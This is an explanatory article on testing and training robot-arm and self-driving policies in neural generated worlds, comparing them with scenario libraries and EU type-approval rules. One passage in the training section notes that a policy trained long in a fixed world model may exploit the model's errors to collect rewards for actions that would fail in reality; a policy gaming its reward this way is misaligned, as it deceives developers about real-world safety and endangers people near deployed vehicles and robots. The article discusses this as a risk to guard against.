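# Validating robot and vehicle policies trained in generated world models

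## How a policy is trained and tested in a generated world

A self-driving car or a modern robot arm acts through a *policy*, a learned program that turns sensor data, and often an instruction in words, into the next action. Developers have long used test tracks, laboratories and hand-built simulators to find out how a new policy behaves before deploying it among people. They now also use *generated worlds*, environments in which a neural network produces what the policy's cameras would show. The robotaxi operator Waymo has built the Waymo World Model, and NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have built others. Some developers also train policies in these worlds. The advantages are largely practical, since a generated world needs little more than a starting scene and computing time, while a physical robot wears out, needs a person to put the objects back after every attempt, and can break things or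 hurt someone when it fails.

The network behind such an environment is a *world model*. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model that predicts how the relevant parts of the surroundings change over time when a robot intervenes in them. A policy, by contrast, picks an action, and a reward model only scores a situation. For testing, it matters most that the predictions depend on what the robot does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plausible prediction from a controllable one, in which different actions lead to correspondingly different futures. A video of a gripper closing and a cup rising may look perfect and still be useless as a test if the cup would have risen whatever the gripper did.

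A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting scene. In an *open-loop test*, developers feed the policy recorded images, which its output cannot change, and compare that output with what the human driver did at that moment. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions change what it receives next. The organisers of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a public contest for driving policies, give the usual reason for preferring closed-loop tests, which is that small planning errors compound. A car that drifts a little towards the kerb gets its next images from nearer the kerb, where the policy may have had less practice, so it may drift further.

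### One test, step by step

The technical report *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a driving test in a generated world. OmniDreams is a world model that generates dashboard-camera video, and it runs inside AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator.

The test starts from a recorded drive. AlpaSim takes the first camera image, a map of the road with its lane lines, signs and crossings, and a box for every vehicle and pedestrian. The policy, a model called Alpamayo, receives the camera images and outputs a trajectory, which is the car's planned path for the next few seconds. AlpaSim moves the car along that path, moves the other traffic, and draws the scene from the car's new position as a diagram of lines and boxes. OmniDreams then turns the diagram into photorealistic video, using a text description of the weather and light and its memory of earlier frames. The policy receives the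 new frames and plans again.

In the report's comparison of policies, this exchange happens every 533 milliseconds because the network generates video in blocks of 16 frames. A 20-second rollout therefore contains about 37 decisions. The movements of the car and the traffic are fixed within each block, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres, so the test provides little information about reactions faster than half a second. AlpaSim itself scores the rollout by counting collisions and departures from the road, but only while the car is within four metres of the path the real car took.

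The loop is simpler for a robot arm because no separate simulator tracks the scene. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings until it could continue a scene according to a list of robot poses. Each test begins with one real image from each of four cameras (overhead, side, and one on each wrist) and an instruction, such as putting red grapes into a certain compartment of a grey box. The policy outputs a stretch of arm movement, Veo generates what the four cameras would show during that movement, and the policy continues from those images. The rollout ends after eight seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it a success or a failure. The team tested 80 combinations of scene and instruction this way and ran the same 80 on real robots for comparison.

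Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, wrote the loop as a formula. Let π be the policy, g the task, **o** the recent images and **a** the next actions. Each round is

**a** ~ π(**o**, g),  **o′** ~ T̂(**o**, **a**),

after which **o′** takes the place of **o**. At the end a judge R̂ assigns the whole sequence a 1 or a 0, and the average over many rollouts is the estimated success rate. A real trial has the same form without the hats: the real world T takes the place of the model T̂, and the real outcome R takes the place of the judge. A generated test can thus go wrong in two separate places. The model may show something that would not have happened, or the judge may misread what the model showed.

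The second risk is misjudging whether the robot succeeded. A hand-built simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can check whether the grapes are in the box, but a video contains no such data. Quevedo and colleagues therefore gave sampled frames and the task description to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), and asked whether the robot had succeeded. On videos with known outcomes, it rarely labeled a failure as a success, which is the more serious error in a safety test. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), however, a different vision-language model judged one group of tasks less reliably, and the policy trained on its judgments improved less on those tasks.

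### Three kinds of generated world

The Veo system is an example of *action-conditioned video*. It computes only pixels, predicting future frames from past frames and the robot's actions. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, see the main advantage of this approach over physics engines in modeling things like cloth, which conventional simulators can handle only with drastic simplifications. But the generated world has no masses, friction, contact forces or list of the objects present, so nothing ensures that an object persists from one frame to the next. Choromanski and colleagues show a rollout in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is interacting with another. They also report trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects, and they name consistent rollouts of a minute or more as a future goal.

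A *3D scene* keeps its shape when the camera turns away. Many such scenes consist of a very large number of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged, coloured blobs, each with a position, a size and an opacity. A renderer can draw them from any viewpoint. Software can reconstruct the splats from recordings of a real place, as NVIDIA's NuRec does for streets, or a world model can generate them from very little input. Splats record where an object's surfaces are and how they look, but not how much the object weighs or how it hinges or bends. A workflow that World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, published with the simulation firm Lightwheel illustrates this gap. World Labs' Marble model generates a splat scene from as little as a 360-degree photograph. Engineers then convert the scene, load it into NVIDIA's physics simulator Isaac Sim, and add the robot, ready-made simulated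 objects, the task and the scoring rules.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a more ambitious version called real-to-sim-to-real, developed by SceniX, a robotics company that joined World Labs in July 2026. Engineers first record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of one real task. The system reconstructs the task as an interactive 3D world, including the physics that matters for it, such as the bending of a cable. To check the reconstruction, the engineers run the same movements on the real robot and in the simulation and compare the results. They then create thousands of variants of the task by changing the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angles, train a policy on these variants, and run it on the real robot. World Labs says that its policies used no real-world training data, although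 real recordings were used to build the world. It also says that several of the policies then worked for an hour without human help. These are the company's own results on tasks it chose. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses a similar method that starts from a single real video, and its policies did better on real robots when they had also trained on varied tasks, with an average gain of 40%.

A splat scene reconstructed from a street recording is sharp along the path the recording car drove but degrades away from it. The *OmniDreams* report finds that when a policy steers well away from that path, NuRec's images quickly lose realism, with blur, ghosting and missing regions.

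OmniDreams belongs to the third kind, the *hybrid*. AlpaSim, a conventional simulator, handles traffic and physics and decides where everything is, while the network only generates the sensor images. The simulator therefore provides a definite record of whether the car hit anything, which pure video cannot, but its record of the scene may disagree with the images. NVIDIA's engineers encountered this problem when they tried to add unusual obstacles by painting them into the first image. The simulator had no box for the new object, so the network received contradictory signals and the video broke up. They then trained a variant of the network with some of the boxes missing, so that it learned to keep a painted object moving sensibly without one. The images improved, but a collision check that reads the simulator's list of boxes would still miss the obstacle, and the car could drive through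 it without penalty.

The hybrid's images also stay far more realistic than NuRec's away from the recorded path, based on a measure that compares the general look of generated and real footage. That measure does not establish that a real camera in the same position would have recorded the same scene.

### Training inside the world

Most policies first learn by imitation. People drive, or steer a robot arm by remote control, and the policy learns to reproduce what they did. The policies that Choromanski and colleagues tested were trained this way, on twelve months of human demonstrations from a fleet of two-armed robots. They then tested the trained policies in Veo and did not use the results to change them.

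Training in a generated world turns those verdicts into lessons. The world model is frozen, which means that its internal settings no longer change. The policy acts in it, a reward scores each rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, did this for a robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. From one starting image and one instruction the policy makes eight attempts of up to 40 steps in a video world model, and GPT-4o marks each attempt 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares every attempt with its own group:

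advantage of attempt k = (r_k − μ) / σ,

where r_k is the attempt's mark and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight marks. Suppose two attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. The algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the two successes and lowers that of the actions in the six failures. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and the group drops out.

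Sharma and colleagues then tested the resulting policy on a real arm, with fifty trials per task. The policy trained on demonstrations alone put an eggplant into a blue sink in 4% of trials, and training in the generated world raised this to 72%. It also raised the success rate for opening a drawer from 40% to 58%, but did not improve the rate for closing one. A policy trained in a hand-built simulator did better than both at closing the drawer but worse than the world-model policy at the other three tasks. These results show that training in a generated world can improve performance on a real arm, though they cover only four tasks on one type of robot.

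For driving, NVIDIA's developer guide to AlpaGym describes the same loop, with AlpaSim as the world and a numerical reward instead of a yes-or-no result. The guide's starter reward gives +1 for each unit of progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small deduction for distance from the recorded path. Nothing in this formula discourages harsh braking, and the guide advises developers to add terms as they notice faults.

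Some systems update the world model between rounds of policy training. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) runs the improved policy in its target environment after each round, uses the recordings to correct the world model, and then repeats the process. One reason is that a policy trained long enough in a fixed model reaches situations the model never learned to predict. The policy may also exploit the model's errors, collecting rewards for actions that would fail in reality. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn in their manipulation survey that a learned simulator can be good enough to rank policies but still unsafe for training them.

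### Finding faults, ranking versions and validating

People use "testing a policy in a generated world" to mean different things, and evidence that is enough for one purpose can be worthless for another.

Finding faults is the least demanding use of the simulator. Choromanski and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards to pictures of a robot's table and let a policy act in the edited scenes. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand near the block. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. A fault found this way can be useful even if the simulator is unreliable, because someone can check it on a real robot. If the generated video had been wrong, the team would have lost only the time spent checking. But a search that finds no faults proves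 very little, since the simulator may be unable to show the fault, or nobody may have thought of the right scene.

Developers constantly need to rank versions of a policy, because training produces far more versions than they can try on hardware. A simulator can be wrong about success rates and still rank policies correctly, as long as it is wrong in much the same way for every policy. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real trials, but in 50% and 40% of trials in a generated world. The simulated rates are far too low, but the order is right. Choromanski and colleagues found a similar pattern with Veo, which ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but gave success rates that were lower than the real ones throughout. World Labs argues that "a useful simulation need not match real-world success rates exactly." The company ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each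 version of a policy that passes a cube from one robot hand to the other, and reports that both sets of trials ranked the versions in the same order.

Some policy rankings are easy for a simulator to reproduce. The *OmniDreams* report compares four policies and finds the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec, which it takes as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. But three of the four policies are the same model with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, and most simulators that draw a recognisable street would probably rank those three correctly. NuRec is also a simulator. The report reasonably argues that NuRec is close to reality near the recorded path, but the comparison did not test the policies in a real car.

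*Validation*, in the strict sense, means showing that the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the system. It requires an absolute risk figure, a limit to compare it with, and a statement of the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work and to which the figure applies. A correct ranking of policies provides none of these, since the best of eight policies may still be too dangerous to use. An hour of faultless work, such as World Labs reports, is impressive for a robot that handles cables, but it provides almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand hours. Engineers disagree about how to obtain the risk figure. Some trust generated worlds, some trust scenario libraries (organised collections of test cases) run in simulators of documented accuracy, and some trust records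 of real operation.

Validating a policy in a generated world raises three questions. One is *fidelity*, or whether a simulated rollout matches what would have happened in reality after the same actions. In early results from Quevedo and colleagues, the world model underestimated the performance of policies whose actions resembled its training data and overestimated the performance of those whose actions did not. Accidents often involve unfamiliar actions, so overestimating performance there is especially dangerous.

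Another is *coverage*, the share of situations arising in real operation that the tests represent. The Veo comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction on five tabletop tasks, and the OmniDreams comparison used 501 street scenes of 20 seconds each, or less than three hours of driving per policy. Such numbers can be enough to rank policies, but the number of scenes alone does not show whether they represent a city's traffic over a year.

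The last is *independence* from training. Sharma and colleagues checked their finished policy in the same world model that had trained it before they moved to the real arm. Developers who follow the AlpaGym guide likewise return to AlpaSim for testing, with scenes they held out from training. Held-out scenes help detect a policy that has memorised its training scenes, but not an error that the simulator makes in every scene, because the policy could adapt to that error throughout training. A policy can also be built from the simulator that tests it. The winner among the four policies in the *OmniDreams* report is a driving policy that NVIDIA made by retraining OmniDreams itself, so in half of the comparison the policy and the simulator came from the same network. The policy also came first in NuRec, which makes bias from the shared network a less likely explanation for its win, but the engineers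 could check this only because they had a second simulator.

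## The case for generated worlds as test grounds

Some of the events that a driving policy most needs to handle are too dangerous to stage with real people and a car weighing nearly two tonnes. Wang Liang, chief architect of the driving group at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave examples when Baidu presented its world model in November 2026: an arguing couple lies down in the car's blind spot, a pedestrian falls there, or a child runs across the road. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the car has about a thirtieth of a second to decide in such cases. In a generated world, engineers can let the car hit a simulated child, change the policy, and rerun the scene with the same child running out from the same place at the same moment.

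Test tracks solve only part of the problem. *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, from the self-driving truck developer Waabi, describes three of their limits. People coordinate the vehicles by hand, so a test is hard to repeat precisely. A track has a small stock of props, while real traffic contains millions of different vehicles as well as animals and debris. Engineers also cannot stage the most dangerous events with these props, because they are solid objects.

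Public roads supply the variety, but testers can't produce a particular situation when they need it. Yang Ze, who leads Baidu's world-model team, said at the same event that each new version of the company's policy needs an average of more than 700,000 km of road testing with a human safety operator on board before it carries passengers. Gasgoo adds that validation must be repeated in every new city, and Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, already runs in 28 cities.

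Besides safety and lower cost, developers want generated worlds to let them rerun a recorded drive with a different action, change the weather or traffic in a scene while leaving the rest alone, and test events their cars have never encountered. Waymo says its world model can do all of this.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced the model in February 2026. Its engineers started with Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate photorealistic environments that a user can move through. They then trained it further for driving, a stage known as *post-training*, so that it could generate camera images and lidar points for the same scene. Lidar is a sensor that measures the distance to surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses, and ordinary video does not contain its data. Waymo's driving policy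 uses lidar alongside cameras, so a test that supplied only images would leave out part of its input. In the announcement, Waymo does not explain how it trained the network to generate lidar points, or give the size of the network or its training set.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) described three parts of the company's AI that all drew on one foundation model: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. The new world model generates the Simulator's environments. Waymo has not explained whether the version built on Genie 3 still shares components with the Driver, so it is unclear whether the test is independent of the policy.

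Engineers can steer the model in three ways:

- *Driving action control* makes the scene respond to particular driving inputs, so that the same recorded moment can continue along a different route.
- *Scene layout control* sets the road layout, the state of the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users.
- *Language control* changes the time of day or the weather through a text prompt, or creates a whole scene from nothing.

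Layout control produces more exact tests than language control. An engineer can place a broken-down truck across the lane and vary its distance to find the point at which the policy starts to fail. A text prompt for a tornado leaves most of the details to the network. Language control is better for producing many variants quickly. Waymo's demonstration changes one drive to six times of day and five kinds of weather. Combining them all would make 30 versions, but all with the same street and the same pattern of traffic.

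The model can also convert dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo shows drives in Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park, and says this method gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because it starts from actual footage. That is true of what the camera filmed, but a dashcam usually faces only forwards and doesn't measure distance, so the model has to generate the side and rear views and every lidar point.

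Long scenes are harder to generate than short ones. Waymo gives the example of two cars negotiating a narrow lane, which may take much longer than an emergency stop. *HorizonDrive* (2026), a paper by university researchers and the company Horizon Robotics, explains why quality falls with time. A world model learns to continue from clean recordings, but in a long rollout it has to continue from its own earlier output. Small faults in one stretch of video carry over into the next and build up until shapes bend and objects change identity. Waymo built a more efficient variant of its model that, it says, runs longer scenes with a "dramatic reduction in compute" while keeping its realism. The company shows the result in sped-up videos, including a drive past a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane, but doesn't report how much computation it saved or how long the scenes stay accurate.

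*HorizonDrive* tests its own remedy, which is to train the model on its own degraded frames so that it learns to recover the real continuation. The measurements stop at about 20 seconds because the recordings in the public dataset end there. The paper shows minute-long rollouts only as examples.

Waymo says that simulating rare events with its model creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark" and prepares its cars for those events before they occur on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. The public evidence is a set of videos that Waymo selected. They show that the model can produce a convincing elephant on a road, but not how often a policy that handles the simulated elephant would also handle a real one.

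### Replaying a drive with a different action

For more than a decade, engineers have replayed recorded drives in simulators, for example to check whether a new version of a car's policy handles heavy traffic better than the old one did. Wang Liang objects that the recorded traffic cannot respond to the new policy, Gasgoo reports. If the new policy changes lanes one second earlier than the old one did, real drivers would adjust, but the recorded cars keep to their old paths. One of them may drive into the test car, and the simulator will log a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

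The images also fail, as NuRec's did when a policy steered well away from the recorded path. Software fits the blobs of a splat reconstruction to the recorded images, so it corrects only what the cameras saw. If a parked van hid a stretch of pavement throughout the drive, no image constrains the blobs there, and the reconstruction may have no blobs there. Surfaces that the cameras did see can also be wrong, because a blob at the wrong depth may still look right from every point on the recorded path. When the simulated car moves two metres to the left, the hidden pavement appears as a hole and the misplaced blobs no longer line up. Waymo attributes the failure of such methods on new routes to missing observations, and says that its fully learned model "maintains good realism and consistency" there.

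A generative model can fill both gaps without having seen the hidden pavement. It makes a plausible guess, drawing something that fits the visible surroundings and resembles what lay beside parked vans in its training videos. *ZYT-World* (ZYT AI Team, 2026), which describes a world model for a production driving system, reports the same effect on roads the car has already driven. The model keeps a limited number of earlier frames in memory. Once a place has dropped out of that memory, the model redraws it from what it learned in training, and a sign or a parked car may look different from before.

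The model's guess matters most when it concerns other people's behaviour. Waymo would like to use its model to test whether its car could safely have driven on when it actually yielded. That depends on what the other driver would have done if the car had driven on, but the recording only shows what the driver did when it yielded. If the model has learned from ordinary traffic that drivers nearly always brake in time, driving on will nearly always look safe.

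Developers have a good answer to part of this objection. To validate a policy, engineers need to know how it copes with the things that might be behind a van, not what was actually behind a particular one. A model that can generate a thousand different continuations of a scene is well suited to that. Engineers can also set the uncertain part themselves instead of leaving it to the network. With layout control, they can run the yielding scene once with the other driver braking and once without.

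This second method also deals with a problem of frequency. The risk from a given kind of event is

P(collision) = P(event) × P(collision | event),

where the last term is the probability of a collision once the event has begun. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000, and that the policy hits one in ten of these pedestrians. It will then hit someone at one van in 100,000. A model that generates such pedestrians at only one van in a million will give an estimate a hundred times too low, however good its images are. But if engineers place a pedestrian behind the van in every rollout, they can use the generated world to find the one-in-ten figure and take the frequency of the event from road records. The model then has to be right only about what follows once the pedestrian appears. That is a much more modest requirement, though it applies only to events that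 somebody has thought to place there.

ZYT's engineers tried to reduce the guessing by giving their model an additional memory that supplies images of the same place from another drive. Since recordings rarely contain two suitable drives through one place, they had a driving policy propose a safe alternative path through each recorded scene and rendered that path from a splat reconstruction. They then trained the network to produce the real recording with the rendering as a reference, using nearly a million pairs of recordings and renderings. In their examples, the model preserves the position and colour of signs better with this memory than without it. They report no separate numerical test of revisited places, and the memory can help only with things that an earlier drive recorded.

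### Events that the fleet never recorded

Conditions that make driving dangerous are rare in fleet recordings. Dry weather, daylight and steady cruising so dominated ZYT's recordings that its engineers discarded many ordinary clips and kept the rare ones. Even after this rebalancing, rain, fog and snow together made up only about 6.3% of the training set, and speeds above 86 km/h made up less than 1%. Pedestrians remained rare compared with motor vehicles.

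Waymo starts from a model that has already learned from much more than driving. It says most of the industry trains simulation models from scratch on each company's own road data, which limits them to that company's experience. People all over the world have filmed floods, tornadoes, fires and large animals. A network that has learned from such videos how water spreads and how an elephant walks can generate a flood or an elephant on a street where none of the company's cars ever encountered one. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a drive out of a raging fire, and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. *HorizonDrive* also builds on a general video generator, Wan, and ZYT designed its network so that it can start from Wan's learned settings.

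The argument is convincing for how things look but weaker for lidar. Waymo's engineers can compare generated lidar with real lidar wherever their cars have driven, but the method is meant for situations the cars have not encountered. This may not matter much for a large solid animal, because lidar mainly records the shape of surfaces, and a network that gets the animal's shape right will probably get the lidar points roughly right. Water, smoke and falling snow are more difficult because they scatter laser pulses or reflect them away from the sensor, which ordinary video does not record. A policy could pass the simulated flood because the lidar points showed a flat, solid-looking surface where a real sensor would have returned almost nothing, or the reverse.

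Video also contains little information about forces. A car's stopping distance on a snowy bridge depends on tyre grip, which may differ greatly between two bridges that look the same. Waymo shows its car on a snow-covered Golden Gate Bridge but does not explain whether the simulation changes how the car brakes there. Videos don't show how often events happen either, since people film what is striking and seldom film an uneventful drive home.

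The method can still find faults. If a policy drives towards a simulated elephant without reacting, its developers have a possible fault to investigate that their own recordings could not have shown them.

### What other developers have measured

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, uses its GAIA models for the same reasons. It built GAIA to generate events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions and sudden cut-ins, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The second version, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), generates video for several cameras at once, with scenes set in Britain, the United States and Germany. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, said in a statement in Automotive World that GAIA-2 would let the company run far more tests of dangerous edge cases than it could on real roads.

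Wayve presented GAIA-3 in December 2025 as a tool for evaluation and validation. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the model has 15 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. It can turn a recorded scene into a dangerous variant, render a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would see it, and change the visual conditions to test how robust a policy is. *Wayve* (2026), a set of unofficial technical notes on the company's models, describes a mode in which GAIA-3 changes the path of Wayve's car while everything else in the scene moves as before. This would supply the missing views, but it would not answer Wang Liang's objection that the traffic does not react.

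Two of Wayve's claims concern accuracy. According to James, early studies show that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results, and the model has cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth of its previous level. The article doesn't give a correlation, the number of drives or the conditions compared. It also omits the starting rejection rate, and a fall from 50% to 10% would mean something quite different from a fall from 5% to 1%. Fewer rejected tests also make testing cheaper, whether or not the accepted tests predict anything. The size of the model and its training set doesn't establish its accuracy.

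Baidu's Apollo World, which the company presented in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026, is more ambitious. In *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, Lucia (2026) reports that Baidu requires a world model to have causality, meaning that the future follows from the past, and interactivity, meaning that the world responds to what the car does. Simulated drivers and pedestrians react to the car, and the system feeds simulated camera and lidar data back to the policy. Baidu says that Apollo World can test complete trips and that the company already uses it to validate Apollo Go as the service expands.

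Lucia's report of the launch doesn't compare simulated trips with real ones. Its two large numbers are the more than a billion frames Baidu used to train the model and the 700,000 km of road testing per version it hopes to save. The claim about complete trips needs the most support, because *HorizonDrive* could measure its own model for only 20 seconds. A city trip may last 20 minutes, and for most of it the policy would be responding to a world that the simulator was extending from its own output.

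The developers of *ZYT-World* publish far more and claim less. They set out four requirements for a world model that is to serve in a closed-loop test:

- *Sensor interchangeability.* The generated images must match the real cameras in number, position, lens and resolution. Otherwise the policy may fail because its input looks unfamiliar, and the engineers will take this for a driving fault. ZYT's cars have three ordinary cameras and four fisheye cameras that each see more than 180 degrees.
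- *Motion response and scene control.* Each new image must depend only on the past and on the car's current movement, while engineers remain able to edit roads, traffic and signals.
- *Spatiotemporal consistency.* The scene must agree across all cameras, over a long rollout, and when the car returns to a place by another route.
- *Real-time deployability.* The network must generate each image within the time that the policy has for its next decision, on an affordable amount of hardware.

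The last two conflict. ZYT's most accurate version refines each stretch of video in 40 steps and uses later frames to improve earlier ones. A closed-loop test doesn't allow this, because the later frames depend on decisions the policy hasn't made yet. The engineers therefore trained a faster network to produce each new piece of video in one step, using only earlier frames. With further engineering, it generates four frames a second for all seven cameras on two graphics processors. A 30-second rollout has 76 steps, so the car's actions can affect the scene about every 0.4 seconds. That is slightly faster than the half-second blocks of OmniDreams, but much slower than the thirtieth of a second in Wang Liang's examples.

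The engineers measured the loss of accuracy by having both networks generate 7.2 seconds of video for 249 recorded scenes and comparing the results with the real recordings. The fast network kept more than 90% of the slow one's score on two standard measures of image similarity. The engineers also ran an object detector on the generated and real videos to check whether it found the same objects. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.712 for the slow network and 0.581 for the fast one. The object detection result matters more for a driving test, because a policy reacts more to vehicles and pedestrians than to overall image similarity. Some of the disagreement may involve distant objects that would not affect a driving decision, and the score does not distinguish these from a missing pedestrian ahead.

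All of these measurements are open-loop and come from ZYT's internal data. No policy drove in the generated scenes, and the engineers call their figures diagnostic proxies that cannot replace closed-loop policy evaluation. Their system is the best documented of the four, but the documentation does not show whether it can be used to validate a policy.

### What the developers still have to show

Before a generated world can be used to validate a driving policy, its developers must show that the policy fails there about as often as it would in reality, and in the same situations. To do so, they need to run the same policy in matched real and simulated drives, and publish the number of drives and the disagreements. Google DeepMind's team made a similar comparison for robot arms in Veo, though only for tabletop tasks. A single realism score is not enough. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reports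 a score of 99.7% for the simulator of Waabi, the company Urtasun leads, but the simulator could still be useless for testing emergency manoeuvres if they make up most of the missing 0.3%.

Testing replay with a different action requires matched drives that leave the recorded route. A team could stage a harmless encounter on a test track and drive it twice, once yielding and once not, then give the model only the first recording and have it generate the second. The team could then compare both the images and the policy's decisions with what really happened. Professional drivers on a track know they are in a test, so the reactions of other road users need a separate check against ordinary traffic. If drivers at real junctions fail to brake in 3% of comparable conflicts, simulated drivers should fail to brake about as often.

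Fewer such checks are possible for events the fleet has never encountered. Engineers can still drive a lidar-equipped car past a flooded test basin or through artificial smoke, and compare the readings with those the model generates for the same scene. If no real counterpart is available, passing the generated test should not lower a policy's estimated risk.

Someone other than the developer will have to set the standard for these comparisons. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working to validate the use of models such as GAIA-3 in safety evaluation through DriveSafeSim, a project with British government funding. The project's most useful result would be a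 public list of the cases where the generated and real drives had different outcomes.

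## The case for scenario libraries and proven simulators

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the European Union, a public authority must approve it, a process called *type-approval*. The officials who grant approvals, and many of the safety engineers who prepare the applications, need more than an unharmed car to count a simulated drive as evidence. They want the scenario specified exactly, the pass criterion fixed before the run, and proof that the simulator is accurate enough for the particular claim.

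*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is one law built on this view. It applies to driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. Authorities assess a set of traffic scenarios, the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, any simulator the manufacturer used, and the arrangements for reporting from vehicles in service. The regulation is older than the world models described so far, but its simulator rules cover every type of simulation, so a manufacturer that relied on a generated world would have to satisfy them.

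### From a hazard to a test case

Engineers find scenarios in recorded drives and crash reports, which show how often an event occurs. Experts also analyze what might go wrong, which can reveal events that nobody has recorded. In a *fault tree analysis*, for instance, they start from an outcome such as striking a cyclist and work backward to everything that could cause it, from a dirty camera to low sun.

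The EU regulation accepts both methods and starts from the vehicle's operational design domain. Engineers list what the vehicle may encounter there and how each thing may behave. The regulation's examples include animals that stand in the lane or walk into it, cyclists on the pavement, debris and runaway shopping carts. They then match each event with the right response, such as yielding or stopping. The engineers have to cover ordinary traffic, critical conditions such as heavy rain, and failures of the vehicle's own parts.

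A test scenario goes through three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes the event in words. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A *concrete scenario* sets each parameter to one value in its range, and testers can run only concrete scenarios.

In a *cut-in*, for example, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The functional scenario might describe a slower car in the next lane moving in front of the automated car on a dry, straight city road. The ranges below are illustrative.

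| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 30–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 10–50 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Gap when the other car is 30 cm into the lane | 5–40 m | 10 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3–1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |

With ten values for each parameter, this sentence becomes 10,000 concrete scenarios. No test track could stage them all, which is the main reason safety engineers also want simulators.

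A manufacturer has to justify its ranges with evidence such as measured driving behaviour or crash data. Under the regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should not be limited to values already found in databases. For example, if the closest recorded cut-in left a gap of six metres, the engineers still have to consider a gap of five.

A *scenario library* stores such descriptions with tags for road type, weather, speed and the other conditions of the ODD, so that the developer of a city shuttle can find the scenarios that apply to it. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI set up Safety Pool, a shared library with scenarios from many organisations. Many libraries use ASAM OpenSCENARIO, a file format from an association of car makers and suppliers. An OpenSCENARIO file specifies where each road user starts, what it does, and what triggers the action. For example, the other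 car changes lanes once the gap has shrunk to 12 metres. Different simulators can run the same file, so developers can compare them.

The EU regulation contains its own small library of scenarios for physical tests. One of these tests, for obstacles in the lane, has 14 variants, including a pedestrian who swerves within the lane, a fallen bicycle, and obstacles placed one behind the other.

A generated world can use a scenario library only if it reproduces what each file specifies, such as a cut-in with a ten-metre gap. In a hybrid such as OmniDreams, AlpaSim places every vehicle, so the simulator's records show a ten-metre gap and engineers need to check only that the images match. In a world generated purely as video, a prompt for a close cut-in may produce a gap of six metres or sixteen, so someone has to measure it in the finished video to know what the policy was tested on.

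### What counts as a pass

For cut-ins, the European Commission sets the limit through the *time to collision* (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. An automated vehicle must avoid the collision if, at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane,

TTC > v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ the time it needs to begin emergency braking, and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. The first term comes from the distance needed to brake away the closing speed, v²/(2β), divided by v. The other two allow for the delay before full braking. For a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. If passengers may be standing or unbelted, it assumes only 2.4 m/s² for cut-ins by other vehicles.

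| Closing speed | Limit, belted passengers | Same limit as a gap | Limit, standing passengers | Same limit as a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 1.90 s | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

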